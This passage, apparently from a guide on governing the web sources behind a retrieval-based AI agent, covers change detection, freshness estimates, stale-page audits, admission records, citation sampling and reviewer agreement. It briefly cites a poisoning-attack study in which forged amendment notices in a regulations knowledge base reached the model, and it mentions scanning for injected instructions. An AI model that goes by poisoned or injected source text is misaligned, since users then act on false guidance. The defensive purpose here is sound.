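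| Best suited to | Exchange rates, tariffs, service status | Guidance, reference pages, community posts |

For most guidance, the safest arrangement is for the agent to answer from a snapshot, give the snapshot's date and link to the live page. Software compares the snapshot with the live page in the background and alerts a reviewer when they differ.

GOV.UK Chat uses a stored copy that the Government Digital Service refreshes continuously while keeping its filters in place. New text can enter the copy without a person reading it, but only from pages that pass the filters, and those pages are all on one website. An organisation that draws on hundreds of unrelated sites has less reason to trust each new version of a page.

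When a new snapshot replaces an old one, the old one has to be removed from the agent's index, because ranking by similarity doesn't distinguish current text from outdated text. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy amended from "30 days" to "60 days", where both versions match a question about the policy almost equally well. The paper also cites VersionRAG, a system that tracks document versions, which reached 90% accuracy on a set of questions, compared with 58% for ordinary retrieval.

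*FRESCO* (2026) tests ranking software with old and new revisions of Wikipedia articles. Some of the current passages don't contain the answer, so sorting by date alone isn't enough. The software has to find a passage that is both current and informative.

Giving a model a stale passage can be worse than giving it none. *Question Answering under Temporal Conflict* (2025) reports that models given passages about changing facts may do worse than models that answer from training alone. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) also concerns this danger, where outdated passages override an answer the model would otherwise have got right.

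### Six events that should reopen a decision

| Trigger | How to detect it | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Edited text | Software compares the live page with the snapshot | A reviewer reads the difference |
| New publisher or redirect | The fetch tool records the final address, and software repeats the registration lookup each month | The internal owner suspends the page, and a reviewer repeats the ownership check |
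| Withdrawal or retraction | Software looks for a banner, a retraction label or a missing page, and looks papers up in a retraction database | Software suspends the page, and the internal owner looks for a replacement |
| New law or product release | A subject specialist follows official announcements and release notes | The specialist lists the pages affected, and a reviewer checks them |
| Reader's complaint | Each answer has a link for reporting a bad source | The internal owner investigates and replies |
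| Conflict with another source | Software compares figures and dates on admitted pages about the same subject | A reviewer decides which page has authority and is current |

A resold domain belongs in the second row and needs the full review because every earlier answer about the publisher may now be wrong. Publishers' own alerts can help identify changes. According to the *GOV.UK content retention and withdrawal archiving policy*, if a department removes a page and redirects its address, the email to subscribers includes the new destination.

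Software that monitors a page for changes will miss a new law, complaint or conflict that concerns the page but leaves it unchanged. Complaints need care because a company may report an accurate page when it dislikes what the page says. An internal owner can suspend a page about drug doses on a plausible complaint and investigate afterwards, but should look for evidence before suspending a restaurant review.

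### Server dates, sitemaps and hashes

The most efficient way to detect an edit is to query the server. As http.dev's *Last-Modified* explains, a server can send a modification date and a version tag (ETag) with a page. On the next visit, the software sends the date back, and the server replies with the code 304 if the page is unchanged, so the software doesn't have to download it again.

This works only if the publisher's server is accurate. A server that assembles a page for each visitor may report a new date every time. HTTP also permits "weak" tags, which may stay the same after some edits. A team can use the 304 reply to save downloads, but it should still fetch the full text periodically.

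A sitemap is a file that lists a site's pages, often with the date each page last changed. Google's *Sitemaps ping endpoint is going away* (2023) tells site owners to give the date of the last significant change, such as a new sentence in the main text but not a small edit to the footer. Google uses these dates to schedule its crawls and stops trusting a site's dates if they are repeatedly wrong. It ignores a separate field in which owners state how often a page changes.

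Last-modified dates in sitemaps are often missing or wrong, according to figures from Microsoft's search engine Bing quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google On lastmod Tag In XML Sitemap*. Of the hosts Bing examined, 58% had a sitemap, and 84% of the sitemaps gave dates. The dates were correct in 79% of cases, wrong in 18% and present for only some pages in 3%. If each percentage applies to the group before it, only about 38% of hosts (0.58 × 0.84 × 0.79) had a sitemap with correct dates.

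The reviewer's own software computes a hash from the downloaded page, so the hash doesn't depend on the publisher's honesty, but it can raise false alarms. If an advert on a page about a medicine changes from "Sale ends Friday" to "Sale ends Monday", the hash of the whole page changes even though the medical text is the same. *Estimation of Web Page Change Rates* (Grimes and Ford, 2008) names adverts, commercial links and tables of contents as common causes of such apparent changes.

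The remedy is to extract the main text, standardise the spacing and hash only the result. The hash will still change if the publisher corrects a comma, but it is a good first test because a matching hash means the extracted text is the same and nobody needs to read it again.

Some methods of detecting changes ignore small edits. *Microscale Evolution of Web Pages* (Grimes and O'Brien, 2008), a study of fast-changing pages, used a simhash, a code that is similar for similar pages. It counted a page as changed if at least six bits of the code differed. This makes sense for a search engine designed to skip trivial edits, but a change to one digit of a dose could easily fall below the cutoff.

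### Similarity scores and reversed meanings

Other systems compare the old and new text using the kind of similarity score used in retrieval, and raise an alert if the score falls below a cutoff. The score mostly reflects how much of the wording changed, so these systems can flag a paragraph that was reworded without changing its meaning and miss a one-word edit that reverses an instruction.

In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) tested a deployed check of this kind, which was meant to raise an alert when similarity fell below 0.60. It caught none of the 56 edits that broke the meaning of an instruction, which scored from 0.832 to 0.9997. Changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" scored 0.9608.

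A stricter cutoff would not have helped much. Harmless rewrites scored between 0.869 and 0.993, in the same range as the dangerous edits. Even with the cutoff that best fitted the test data, balanced accuracy stayed below 58%, little better than guessing.

Changed quantities were among the worst cases. An instruction with a changed quantity scored as closer to the original than a harmless rewrite in about 84% of comparisons in one set of test texts and about 93% in the other. For edits that weakened "must" to "should", the results were at least as bad in the first set and nearly as bad in the second. The score was only slightly worse than chance for added or removed negations.

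This also happens with ordinary prose. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) takes a long sentence saying that funding "may" be available and changes "may" to "may very well", which gives a similarity of 0.96 to the original. Negating the original sentence instead gives a higher similarity, 0.98, even though it reverses the meaning.

Frias's test sets are small, and one project produced them all, so the exact rates may not hold elsewhere. Some language models that compute these scores did much better when the dangerous and harmless edits changed similar amounts of wording. But switching to the best of them failed on separately written texts, as did using a model trained to judge whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. A team that tests a repair only on its own examples may therefore wrongly conclude that it works.

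### Checking numbers, dates, negations and names separately

Software can look directly for the details whose change would matter most:

1. Extract the main text of the snapshot and the live page, and match up their sentences.
2. In each pair, list the numbers with their units, the dates, the negations and limits ("not", "never", "unless", "except"), the words of obligation ("must", "should", "may") and the named people, organisations, places and products.
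3. Compare the lists in order, so that the software notices if the adult and child doses have swapped places.
4. Send any difference to a reviewer, with the old and new sentences side by side.
5. Treat a sentence that exists in only one version as a difference, because the publisher may have added or deleted a warning.

| Edit | Hash of whole page | Hash of main text | Similarity score | Separate check of details |
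|---|---|---|---|---|
| An advert changes | Alert | No alert | No alert | No alert |
| "5 mg" becomes "50 mg" | Alert | Alert | Probably no alert | Alert |
| "Do not" loses its "not" | Alert | Alert | Probably no alert | Alert |
| A paragraph is reworded with the same meaning | Alert | Alert | Depends on the cutoff | Usually no alert |
| "Withhold" becomes "administer" | Alert | Alert | No alert | No alert |

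The last row shows a serious gap. Frias's most striking edit changes no number, date, negation or name, so the separate check would miss it. On subjects such as medicine and law, a person should read every changed sentence. Elsewhere, reviewers can use the separate check to choose which changes to read first, and a language model to search the rest for reversed instructions.

The team should test the software before relying on it. They can copy some approved pages, change a dose in one and delete a "not" in another, then count how many of the edits it reports. Someone who didn't build the software should write the edits, since Frias found that repairs failed when a different person wrote the test texts.

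### How long a stored copy stays current

The standard model treats a page's changes as random events that happen at a steady average rate, known as a Poisson process. Cho (2001), in *Crawling the Web*, used it to calculate how often a search engine should revisit its pages. Let *r* be the average number of changes per day and *T* the number of days between checks. The probability that a page has not changed *t* days after a check is e^(−*rt*). Averaging this from one check to the next gives the share of time that the copy is current:

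share current = (1 − e^(−*rT*)) ÷ (*rT*).

For a page that changes once every 30 days on average, *r* is 1/30:

| Days between checks | Share of time the copy is current |
|---|---|
| 90 | 32% |
| 30 | 63% |
| 7 | 89% |

Checking the page as often as it changes on average would keep the review current only 63% of the time, because the changes come at irregular intervals. Some intervals between checks contain no change, others contain several, and a change can go unnoticed for weeks. To reach 80%, the team would need to check this page about every 14 days.

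The formula assumes that each check brings the copy up to date immediately. If a reviewer takes ten days to approve a new version, the copy stays out of date for those ten days too. More frequent checks help little when changes are already waiting for review.

Checking at regular intervals also keeps content fresher than checking at random. When pages are checked as often as they change, on average, Cho's formulas give a freshness of 63% for fixed intervals and 50% for completely random ones. A team that checks a page only when a user happens to ask about it is on a completely random schedule.

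Cho proved that checking each page in proportion to how often it changes never keeps more of a collection current than checking every page equally. Suppose one page changes nine times a day, another changes once a day, and software can make ten checks a day. Nine checks on the first page and one on the second keep each copy current 63.2% of the time. Five checks on each keep the first copy current 46.4% of the time and the second 90.6%, for an average of 68.5%. Extra checks on the first page achieve little because it soon changes again.

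That result gives every page equal weight. A reviewer should still check a page about drug doses more often than one about office furniture, even if both change at the same rate.

### Estimating how often a page changes

To use the formula, a team needs an estimate of *r*. Dividing the number of observed changes by the number of days underestimates *r*, because a page that changes three times between two checks appears to have changed once. Cho derived a better estimator and published it with his adviser, Hector Garcia-Molina, in 2003.

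Suppose software makes *n* checks, *T* days apart, and finds the page unchanged in *u* of them. Under the model, the probability of no change between two checks is e^(−*rT*). The observed share *u*/*n* estimates that probability:

e^(−*rT*) ≈ *u*/*n*, so *r* ≈ −ln(*u*/*n*) ÷ *T*.

If the page had changed at every check, *u* would be zero and the estimate infinite. Cho avoided this by adding 0.5 to both counts, a value he chose because it brings the average estimate close to the true rate:

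*r* ≈ −ln((*u* + 0.5) ÷ (*n* + 0.5)) ÷ *T*.

For example, if six of ten weekly checks find a change, simple division gives 6/70 changes per day, or about one every 12 days. Cho's estimator gives −ln(4.5/10.5) ÷ 7 ≈ 0.121, or about one every 8 days. At that rate, the team would have to check the page slightly more often than every four days to keep its copy current 80% of the time.

Cho tested the estimator on the change histories of real web pages. For 83% of the pages, it came closer than simple division to his best measure of the true change rate. A simulated crawler that used the estimator to plan its visits detected 4.89 million changes, about 18% more than one that used simple division.

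The estimator is unreliable when a page is new to the collection. If ten checks find no change, it gives a rate of zero, which implies that the page will never change. To correct this, Grimes and Ford added two invented observations to every page's record, one with a change and one without, chosen to match the rates of typical pages. In their sample, a first interval of about 11 days gave the most accurate early estimates.

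The model's assumptions often fail:

- Changes follow schedules. Grimes and O’Brien checked thousands of fast-changing pages every hour and found that relatively few strictly fitted the model, although only a small portion differed from it significantly. Many changed at exactly 24-hour intervals, and changes were rarer at night and at weekends.
- One change can lead to another. *Modeling Updates of Scholarly Webpages Using Archived Data* (2020) concedes that updates are not always independent. A publisher who has just rewritten a page, for instance, may correct it twice the same week.
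- The rate can change. A page about an election may change daily during the campaign and hardly ever afterwards.
- Some pages almost never change. *Change Detection and Notification of Webpages* (2019) points out that the model treats every page as dynamic, even one whose only change will be its removal.

The model is therefore useful for setting a starting interval between checks of ordinary pages. But if a ministry always updates its fees on 1 April, software should check the page on that day, however often the page changes on average.

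The choice of detector also affects the estimated rate of change. If the detector hashes the whole page, a new advert every day will count as a daily change and lead to far too many checks. The detector should count changes only in the text that the agent uses.

### When a page becomes false without changing

A copy can match the live page exactly and still be wrong if the facts the page describes have changed. *How we're preventing AI misinformation at DBT* (Di Tunno and Starr, 2026) describes a case at the UK's Department for Business and Trade (DBT) in which a Google AI overview gave the cost of setting up a charity as £40 by post or £13 online. The fee for registering a company had been £124 by post or £100 online since 1 February 2026.

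The AI system used an old, unmaintained GOV.UK page because it mentioned charities and so fitted the question better, even though the main government page had the right fee. A change detector would not have flagged the old page, because nobody had edited it.

Someone who knew about the new fee could have searched for pages that still gave the old one. The organisation also needs a calendar review, for changes that nobody there hears about. The internal owner sets a date by which a reviewer must look at the page again, even if it hasn't changed and no one has complained.

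The reviewer should then compare the page's main claims with the current rule, fee table or product manual, because a page that hasn't changed since last year may still be out of date. DBT's new maintenance plan requires a review at least every six months for the regulatory guidance it covers. That is a sensible default for pages on fees and legal duties, but a page on the history of a law can wait longer. If a page gives an end date, the reviewer should check it before then.

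DBT is testing a box on its pages that shows when someone last reviewed them and when the next review is due. All the participants in its user research so far said the box made them more likely to use and trust the page. An agent's reviewer can use the box as evidence that the page is maintained and record the next review date. But a review date doesn't prove the content is right, and a missed date is a reason to check it.

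### The UK Department for Business and Trade's audit

DBT also looked for old pages that might mislead AI systems. Its audit selected GOV.UK pages that met four criteria:

- nobody had updated the page in five years;
- it had fewer than 11 views in those five years;
- it was a type of content meant to give current information, such as guidance;
- it had no owner, because a predecessor department had published it and nobody had transferred it to DBT.

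The team immediately found 150 pages that met all four criteria. A page with two views a year could do little harm before AI search, but that one page can now supply an answer that many people see.

*Retire outdated content*, GOV.UK's guidance for publishers, describes how a department can either withdraw a page, which leaves it on the site under a banner marking it as no longer current, or unpublish it, which removes the page and allows a redirect. DBT rejected banners because participants in earlier user research had skipped over them and because the team wanted to guarantee that AI systems wouldn't pick up the text. It decided to redirect the pages instead, and Di Tunno and Starr show a National Archives page as an example destination.

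Redirects are better than banners for AI systems, because a program that splits a page into passages may separate the banner from the outdated fee. Even with a redirect, an agent with open web search might find the old fee in the National Archives copies. This depends on whether AI crawlers can read those copies, which a reader asks in a comment under the post. An organisation can keep its own agent from finding the old fee there by blocking the archive for questions about current rules.

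The criteria are deliberately narrow. They would have missed a page that met the other three but had 20 views, and a popular page with an obsolete fee. Di Tunno and Starr call the 150 pages a small dent, but they are comparing them with the whole of GOV.UK, not with the department's own pages. They don't report whether removing the pages made AI answers more accurate. In their one example of an improvement, Copilot's answer about holiday lets got better after the department published a new page listing the rules, not after it removed pages.

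Ownership may be the hardest criterion to check. The Department for Business and Trade's *Content isn't static* (2026) describes a review of flagged pages that carried the department's tag. Staff had to confirm who owned each page before deciding whether to update or retire it.

An organisation with its own agent can run a similar audit on its source set, looking for pages that have no internal owner or that no one has reviewed for a long time. It should not wait until a page is five years old. It should also count how often the agent retrieves each page, because the number of human visitors is a poor measure of the page's effect on answers.

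Press releases need a separate rule. In a reply to a comment, Di Tunno says that AI systems have taken figures from press releases after the department updated the main guidance. A press release from 2024 can remain an accurate record of what the government announced, so the reviewer can keep it for questions about the past and exclude it for questions about current fees.

### What to do after a trigger

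1. Suspend the page. Software puts it in quarantine. If an edit affects only wording on a low-risk subject, the agent can keep using the approved snapshot for a few days. If the edit changes a dose, a fee or a legal duty, the snapshot should go into quarantine too, because the publisher may have been correcting an error.
2. Review the difference. The reviewer compares the two versions and repeats the checks that the trigger affects. Edited text always needs a new scan for injected instructions. For a new law, the reviewer has to look outside the page, since its text may be the same.
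3. Readmit or remove. The reviewer approves the new version, approves it with tighter limits, or removes the page. If the page was the agent's only source on the subject, the internal owner looks for a replacement, and until then the agent says that it has no current source.
4. Delete what came from the old version. This includes passages in the search index, summaries that another model wrote from the page, and stored answers.
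5. Test the result. Someone asks the questions that the old page used to answer and checks both the answer and its citations.

To save time and money, some systems store answers and reuse them when similar questions arrive. The settings Frias examined include a cache that reuses an answer at a similarity of 0.8. Stored answers are easy to overlook, and deleting a page doesn't delete the answers that relied on it. Several differently worded questions may also return the same stored answer. Each answer should therefore be stored with a list of the page versions it relied on, so that software can find and delete every answer based on the old text. Without such a list, the safe course is to empty the whole cache.

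If the organisation needs the old snapshot as a record, it should keep it somewhere the agent can't search. It needs to deal separately with copies held by others. GOV.UK's policy warns departments that the National Archives may still hold a snapshot of a page they removed because it contained personal data, and tells them to ask for that snapshot to be removed from public view.

Suppose an agent's source set had included the old charity page when the registration fee rose on 1 February 2026. The subject specialist would have told the internal owner about the new fee, and software would have searched the source set for pages that still said £13. The reviewer would have checked the charity page against the Companies House fee table and removed the page from the set. Software would then have deleted the page's passages and every stored answer that drew on them, so that the next person to ask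 would be told the fee was £100.

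## Making, recording and auditing the decision

In the charity-page example, the subject specialist could warn the internal owner only if someone had written down the owner's name. An admission record holds that name, the answers to the review's questions and the decision. Software uses the record to apply the decision, and an auditor can use it to find out what the reviewer knew at the time.

### The admission record

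| Field | What to enter |
|---|---|
| Address and scope | The final web address, and whether the decision covers one page, a section or the whole site |
| Snapshot identifier | The hash and date of the copy that the reviewer read |
| Publisher and evidence | Who controls the page, with a link or document that confirms it |
| Internal owner | A named person and a deputy |
| Audience | Country, profession, product version or level of knowledge, or "no limit found" |
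| Factual status | Rule in force, opinion, draft and so on |
| Claims it may support | The kinds of sentence the agent may cite it for, and any it may not |
| Injection check | The text scanned, the date, and the reviewer's ruling on each match |
| Review triggers | The events that reopen the decision, and the next calendar review |
| Decision and reason | One of four outcomes, with any limits |
| Reviewer and date | Who decided, and when |

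Some published designs attach part of this record to the document. *Knowledge-as-Skill* (2026) gives the example of a guide to handling technical incidents. A conversion program produced the guide on 14 August 2026, people verified it the next day, and it counts as stale six months after conversion. Recording the producer and the verifier separately is useful when software writes or converts the text. But the example lists only a "platform-team" as verifier, and an auditor will get a better explanation from a named person.

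*Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (2025) describes an assistant for operators of a particle detector at CERN, the European physics laboratory. Experts assign each document a type and a period of validity. Operators see the document's identifier, version and timestamp with the answer. A log of changes to the collection helps investigators if a recommendation has a bad outcome.

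Software has to apply the decision before it indexes a page. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tested attacks on a system that answers questions about building regulations. The most effective defence was a list of approved documents with their hashes. If a filter removed an unapproved document's passages only at the time of answering, the descriptions that the system had extracted from the document and linked in a graph still reached the model. The system repeated forged amendment notices in every test, so an apparent update to an admitted document needs its own approval.

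### Four outcomes

- Admit: the agent may use the page for the claims in the record, and software doesn't have to keep it from any users.
- Admit with limits: the agent may use the page only for certain readers, product versions, dates or claims, and software enforces those limits.
- Quarantine: the reviewer names the missing evidence and sets a deadline.
- Reject: the agent may not retrieve the page, and the reviewer records what new evidence would change the decision.

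Rejected pages need records too. Without them, a colleague may repeat the review next month, and nobody can check whether the rejections were fair.

### Four invented candidates

Suppose an energy company runs an agent that advises householders in one country about heating. On 1 December 2026, its reviewer has four candidates.

The energy ministry's guidance page explains how much a heat pump grant is, who can get it and how to apply. The ministry sets the grant, and the page is meant for the same householders the agent serves, so the reviewer approves the page.

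Brennick, a thermostat maker, has a help page on resetting its B4 model. The steps apply only to software version 3. Brennick also claims on the page that the B4 cuts heating bills by 20%, but the maker is a poor authority on that. The reviewer approves the page as a source for the reset steps only.

The accepted answer in a forum thread explains how to reconnect a B4 that lost Wi-Fi after update 3.2. The fix involves turning off a router setting, and a later reply warns that this disconnected the owner's printer. A colleague tries the fix on a B4 and it works. The reviewer admits the thread as one owner's report, provided the agent includes the warning.

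The last candidate is a two-week-old site that claims to be the heating safety regulator's new portal, where householders can check an installer's licence and pay for an inspection. The regulator's established website doesn't mention it. The reviewer quarantines the portal and writes to the regulator at an address on the established website. Until the regulator replies, the agent sends users to the established website.

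| Field | Ministry's grant page | Brennick's reset page | Forum thread | Supposed portal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address and scope | Grant page only | Reset page only | This thread only | Whole site |
| Snapshot | Copy 101, 1 December | Copy 102, 1 December | Copy 103, all 14 posts, 1 December | Copy 104, 1 December |
| Publisher and evidence | Ministry, in the government directory | Brennick, address printed in the B4 manual | Forum user, identity unknown | Unknown, no link from the regulator |
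| Internal owner | A. Lund | P. Okoro | P. Okoro | A. Lund |
| Audience | Householders nationwide | B4 owners, version 3 | B4 owners, version 3.2 | Householders, if genuine |
| Factual status | Rule in force | Reference, with one marketing claim | Opinion | Not settled |
| May support | Grant amount, eligibility, how to apply | Reset steps, not savings | One owner's report, with the warning | Nothing |
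| Injection check | No match | No match | No match | No match |
| Triggers | Edit, new budget, review on 1 June | Edit, new version, review on 1 June | Edit, new reply, new version | Regulator's reply, deadline 1 March |
| Decision | Admit | Admit with limits | Admit with limits | Quarantine |
| Reviewer and date | R. Sato, 1 December | R. Sato, 1 December | R. Sato, 1 December | R. Sato, 1 December |

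Now change one fact about each:

| Change | Does the decision reopen? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The ministry raises the grant from €4,000 to €5,000 | Yes | Software suspends the page and the old copy, and the reviewer checks and admits the new text |
| Brennick adds a winter-sale banner | No | The main text and its hash are the same |
| Brennick releases version 3.3 | Yes, for the thread | A colleague tests whether the fault and the fix still exist, and the reviewer adjusts the version limit |
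| The regulator replies that it has no new portal | Yes | The reviewer rejects the site and blocks its domain |

The new software version also reopens the decision on Brennick's own page, though the reviewer may only need to confirm that the reset steps still work.

### A published control for financial firms

The FSI Agent Governance Framework's *Start Here* page introduces a public collection of 71 controls for US financial institutions that use Microsoft 365 agents. One of them, *Control 2.16*, covers the sources behind agents built in Copilot Studio. It has three levels of strictness, to which the framework's *Portal Walkthrough* adds rules on outside websites:

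| Level | Main requirements | Outside websites |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Users manage their own sources and review them yearly | Allowed |
| Team | Approved sources only, a content owner, quarterly review | Restricted |
| Enterprise, including customer-facing agents | Formal approval, version history, alerts for stale content, logged citations | Prohibited |

The AI governance lead sets the criteria for approval, the content owner reviews a source and keeps it accurate, the SharePoint administrator sets up the document libraries, and the compliance officer approves regulatory sources. The control in the FSI Agent Governance Framework recommends an alert after 90 days without an update, or 30 days for regulatory content, but the framework's figures aren't consistent. For team agents, the walkthrough gives 365 days, while a script for the same control suggests 180.

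Microsoft's products provide version history, permissions and filters. According to the control, they lack content hashes, change detection, tamper checks and tests of citation accuracy. Firms also have to build the approval process and alerts themselves, using Microsoft's automation tool. The framework offers a separate add-on, *RAG Source Validator*, for integrity checks and change detection.

The control is more useful for internal documents than for web pages. Its required columns include an owner, an approval date and a next review date, but not the page's audience or the claims the page may support. At the strictest level, it bans outside sites rather than vetting them.

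The framework is published on GitHub under the account "judeper" and is not a regulator's rule. Its *Legal Disclaimer* (2026) refers to "authors and contributors" without naming an organisation. It describes the material as informational and does not guarantee compliance.

The early 2026 version of the control also cites guidance that US bank regulators replaced in April. *Model Risk Management* (2026), from one of those regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), announces the new guidance, which excludes generative and agentic AI and sets no enforceable standards. The framework's *Control 2.6* records the change and argues that other rules still require firms to govern agents with similar rigour. A firm that adopts the control should check with its compliance staff which rules apply.

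### Estimating the cost

Einarsson and colleagues paid their reviewers ISK 1,500 (about €10.45) per reviewed answer. Web answers have an average of 5.8 sources, so this comes to about €1.80 per citation, although the fee also covered scoring the answer. The reviewers didn't have to trace ownership or scan for injections, so a full admission review would probably cost more.

Suppose an organisation has 400 admitted pages and reviews each twice a year. It also gets 20 new candidates a month and 15 alerts a month that need a person to review them. That makes 800 + 240 + 180 = 1,220 reviews a year, or about €12,750 at the Icelandic fee. Having a second person repeat a fifth of the reviews raises the total to about €15,300. If the budget is too small, the team can review low-risk pages less often or remove pages that the agent rarely retrieves. Rushing every review would also save money, but the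 records would then show more checking than anyone had done.

### Auditing a sample of citations

An auditor should sample from the agent's citation log, because a sample from the list of approved pages would miss any page the agent cited without approval. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes logs of the documents retrieved, the text passed to the model and the citations it produced. Such logs aren't tamper-evident, and the model writes the citations, so the auditor should also open the stored snapshot and check its hash.

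For each citation, the auditor decides whether the page was fit to support that claim, and counts misreported pages separately.

Suppose 10 of 200 citations are bad, or 5%. Another sample would probably give a somewhat different figure. A 95% Wilson interval gives a range for the true rate, calculated by a method that captures it in about 95% of samples. With *p* as the observed share, *n* as the sample size and *z* = 1.96, the interval is

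(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*).

For this sample, that is (0.0596 ± 0.0317) ÷ 1.0192, or about 2.7% to 9.0%. If the organisation tolerates at most 5%, the audit hasn't shown that the true rate is within that limit. The whole interval would fall below 5% only if the sample contained three or fewer bad citations. Even with none, a true rate of up to 1.9% would remain plausible. Checking four times as many citations roughly halves the width of the interval. For example, 40 bad citations in 800 give an interval of 3.7% to 6.7%.

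The formula assumes that the citations are independent. At the Icelandic fee, an auditor could check all the sources in 35 answers for about €370, which would give about 200 citations. Taking one citation from each of 200 answers could cost up to €2,090. Bad citations tend to cluster in the same answers, so the cheaper sample is less informative and its Wilson interval would be too narrow.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates auditors of US public companies, warns in *AS 2315* that an auditor may fail to recognise an error even after examining every item. An auditor who doesn't know that a supposed local newspaper is a campaign site will pass it, however large the sample. Including a few known bad pages in the sample helps to measure how often auditors miss such problems.

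### Wrongful rejections and unanswered questions

Because a reviewer can keep out every bad source by rejecting everything, the study of building regulations recommends reporting the share of questions answered, and the accuracy of those answers, alongside any safety figure. The Icelandic archive illustrates the problem with narrow coverage, since it addressed fewer than half the test questions.

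To measure wrongful rejections, an auditor can take a random sample of rejected and long-quarantined pages and give them to a second reviewer who doesn't know the first decision. If 6 of 60 should have been accepted, the estimated error rate is 10%, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 5% to 20%. The auditor should also sample questions that the agent declined and check whether a rejected page could have answered them. Some refusals will be correct because no good source exists.

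Medical researchers face a similar problem when they screen abstracts for studies to include in a review. *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening* cites a randomised trial in which single reviewers missed 13% of relevant studies and pairs missed 3%. Using one reviewer saves about 60% of the screening time. *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews using prioritization tools* cites earlier research in which the share of relevant studies missed ranged from 0 to 58%, with a median of 5%.

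These figures concern relevance, not trustworthiness, and the rule for combining two reviewers' verdicts should differ for web pages. Researchers can keep any abstract that either reviewer selects, because they will read the full paper later. If one vote were enough to admit a web page, adding a second reviewer would reduce wrongful rejections but let in more bad pages. A third person should therefore settle split decisions.

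### Why reviewers disagree

Reviewers may disagree because one of them missed a fact, because the written rule is vague, or because they weigh the same facts differently. One Icelandic reviewer described a personal blog that cited no sources but was written by a very experienced expert, and called its reliability a matter of judgement. A firm decision from a single reviewer can hide such doubts. In a double review, two people judge the same page without seeing each other's verdict, which reveals any disagreement between them.

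The share of matching verdicts can look better than it is. If two reviewers each approve 90% of pages at random, they will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. Kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

These two reviewers would have a kappa of 0. But kappa can understate agreement when nearly all verdicts are the same. The Icelandic reviewers agreed 74% of the time on whether an answer was free of invented content, yet their kappa was −0.21. Their score on Gwet's AC1, which is less affected by lopsided verdicts, was 0.66. Their AC1 for whether an answer was publishable was only 0.29.

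Agreement can be higher on narrower questions. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) had two experts apply written standards to about 150 citations. Their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure on which 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.83 for sorting sources into six types and 0.69 for deciding whether an outlet was state-controlled. Both scores exceeded the team's minimum of 0.67. The Icelandic study used a different measure and task, so the results aren't directly comparable, but the higher agreement here is a reason to have reviewers fill in each field of the record before giving an overall verdict.

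In Goldfarb and colleagues' procedure, a senior expert settles individual disagreements, and the team rewrites the standard when disagreements recur. If experts differ for deeper reasons, a larger group decides, by majority vote if necessary. The researchers concede that a single final label hides uncertainty. An admission record can preserve that uncertainty by keeping both verdicts and the reasons for them.

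Written standards also help automated reviewers. An AI judge that applied the experts' standards agreed well with the experts on which sources were bad, with a kappa of 0.79. Two coding agents that wrote their own standards scored 0.03 and 0.30. The comparison is somewhat unfair because those agents did not have the experts' definition of a bad source. A team that uses a model to pre-screen candidate sources should supply its own definition and test the model against its reviewers' decisions.

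Having two people review a sample shows how often they disagree, but it doesn't correct decisions outside it. *Enhancing the quality of systematic reviews and meta-analyses* gives the example of 1,000 articles, half of them screened by two people who agree 90% of the time. In the other half, a single reviewer could have discarded up to 50 articles that deserved a full reading. If a sample of web pages shows frequent disagreement about one kind of source, two people should review every page of that kind.

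### Signs of a review done only on paper

| Sign | How to test it |
|---|---|
| One person approved hundreds of pages in an afternoon | Compare the approval times with the length of the pages |
| Every record gives the same reason, such as "official site" | Open the evidence for ten records |
| Nobody has ever rejected or limited a page | Submit a few unsuitable test pages |
| The internal owner has left or doesn't know about the page | Ask the owners of 20 random pages when they last checked them |
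| The review date moves forward but the notes never change | Ask which current rule or manual the reviewer compared the page with |
| The limits exist only in the record | Ask the agent a question from outside the limits |
| The agent cites a page that has no record | Compare the citation log with the records |

None of these signs is proof by itself. A team may have approved hundreds of pages in an afternoon because they came from one publisher that it had already reviewed carefully.

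A signed form is weaker evidence than a test. The FSI Agent Governance Framework's *Verification & Testing* page has someone sign a statement that all sources are approved and monitoring is active. Much of the evidence it calls for is screenshots of settings. One of its tests is more informative. The tester uploads a document without approving it, then checks that the agent can't use it.

An automated report can also look clean because the script behind it checked nothing. According to the framework, connecting one of its scripts to the wrong Microsoft cloud returns no results, which looks like a pass. Its overall validation script can also report a pass after skipping the step that lists each agent's sources, because newer versions of PowerShell, Microsoft's scripting tool, can't run that step. A report should therefore state how many sources the script examined and which checks it skipped.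 The team can test the report by adding one unapproved source to a test agent and running the report again.
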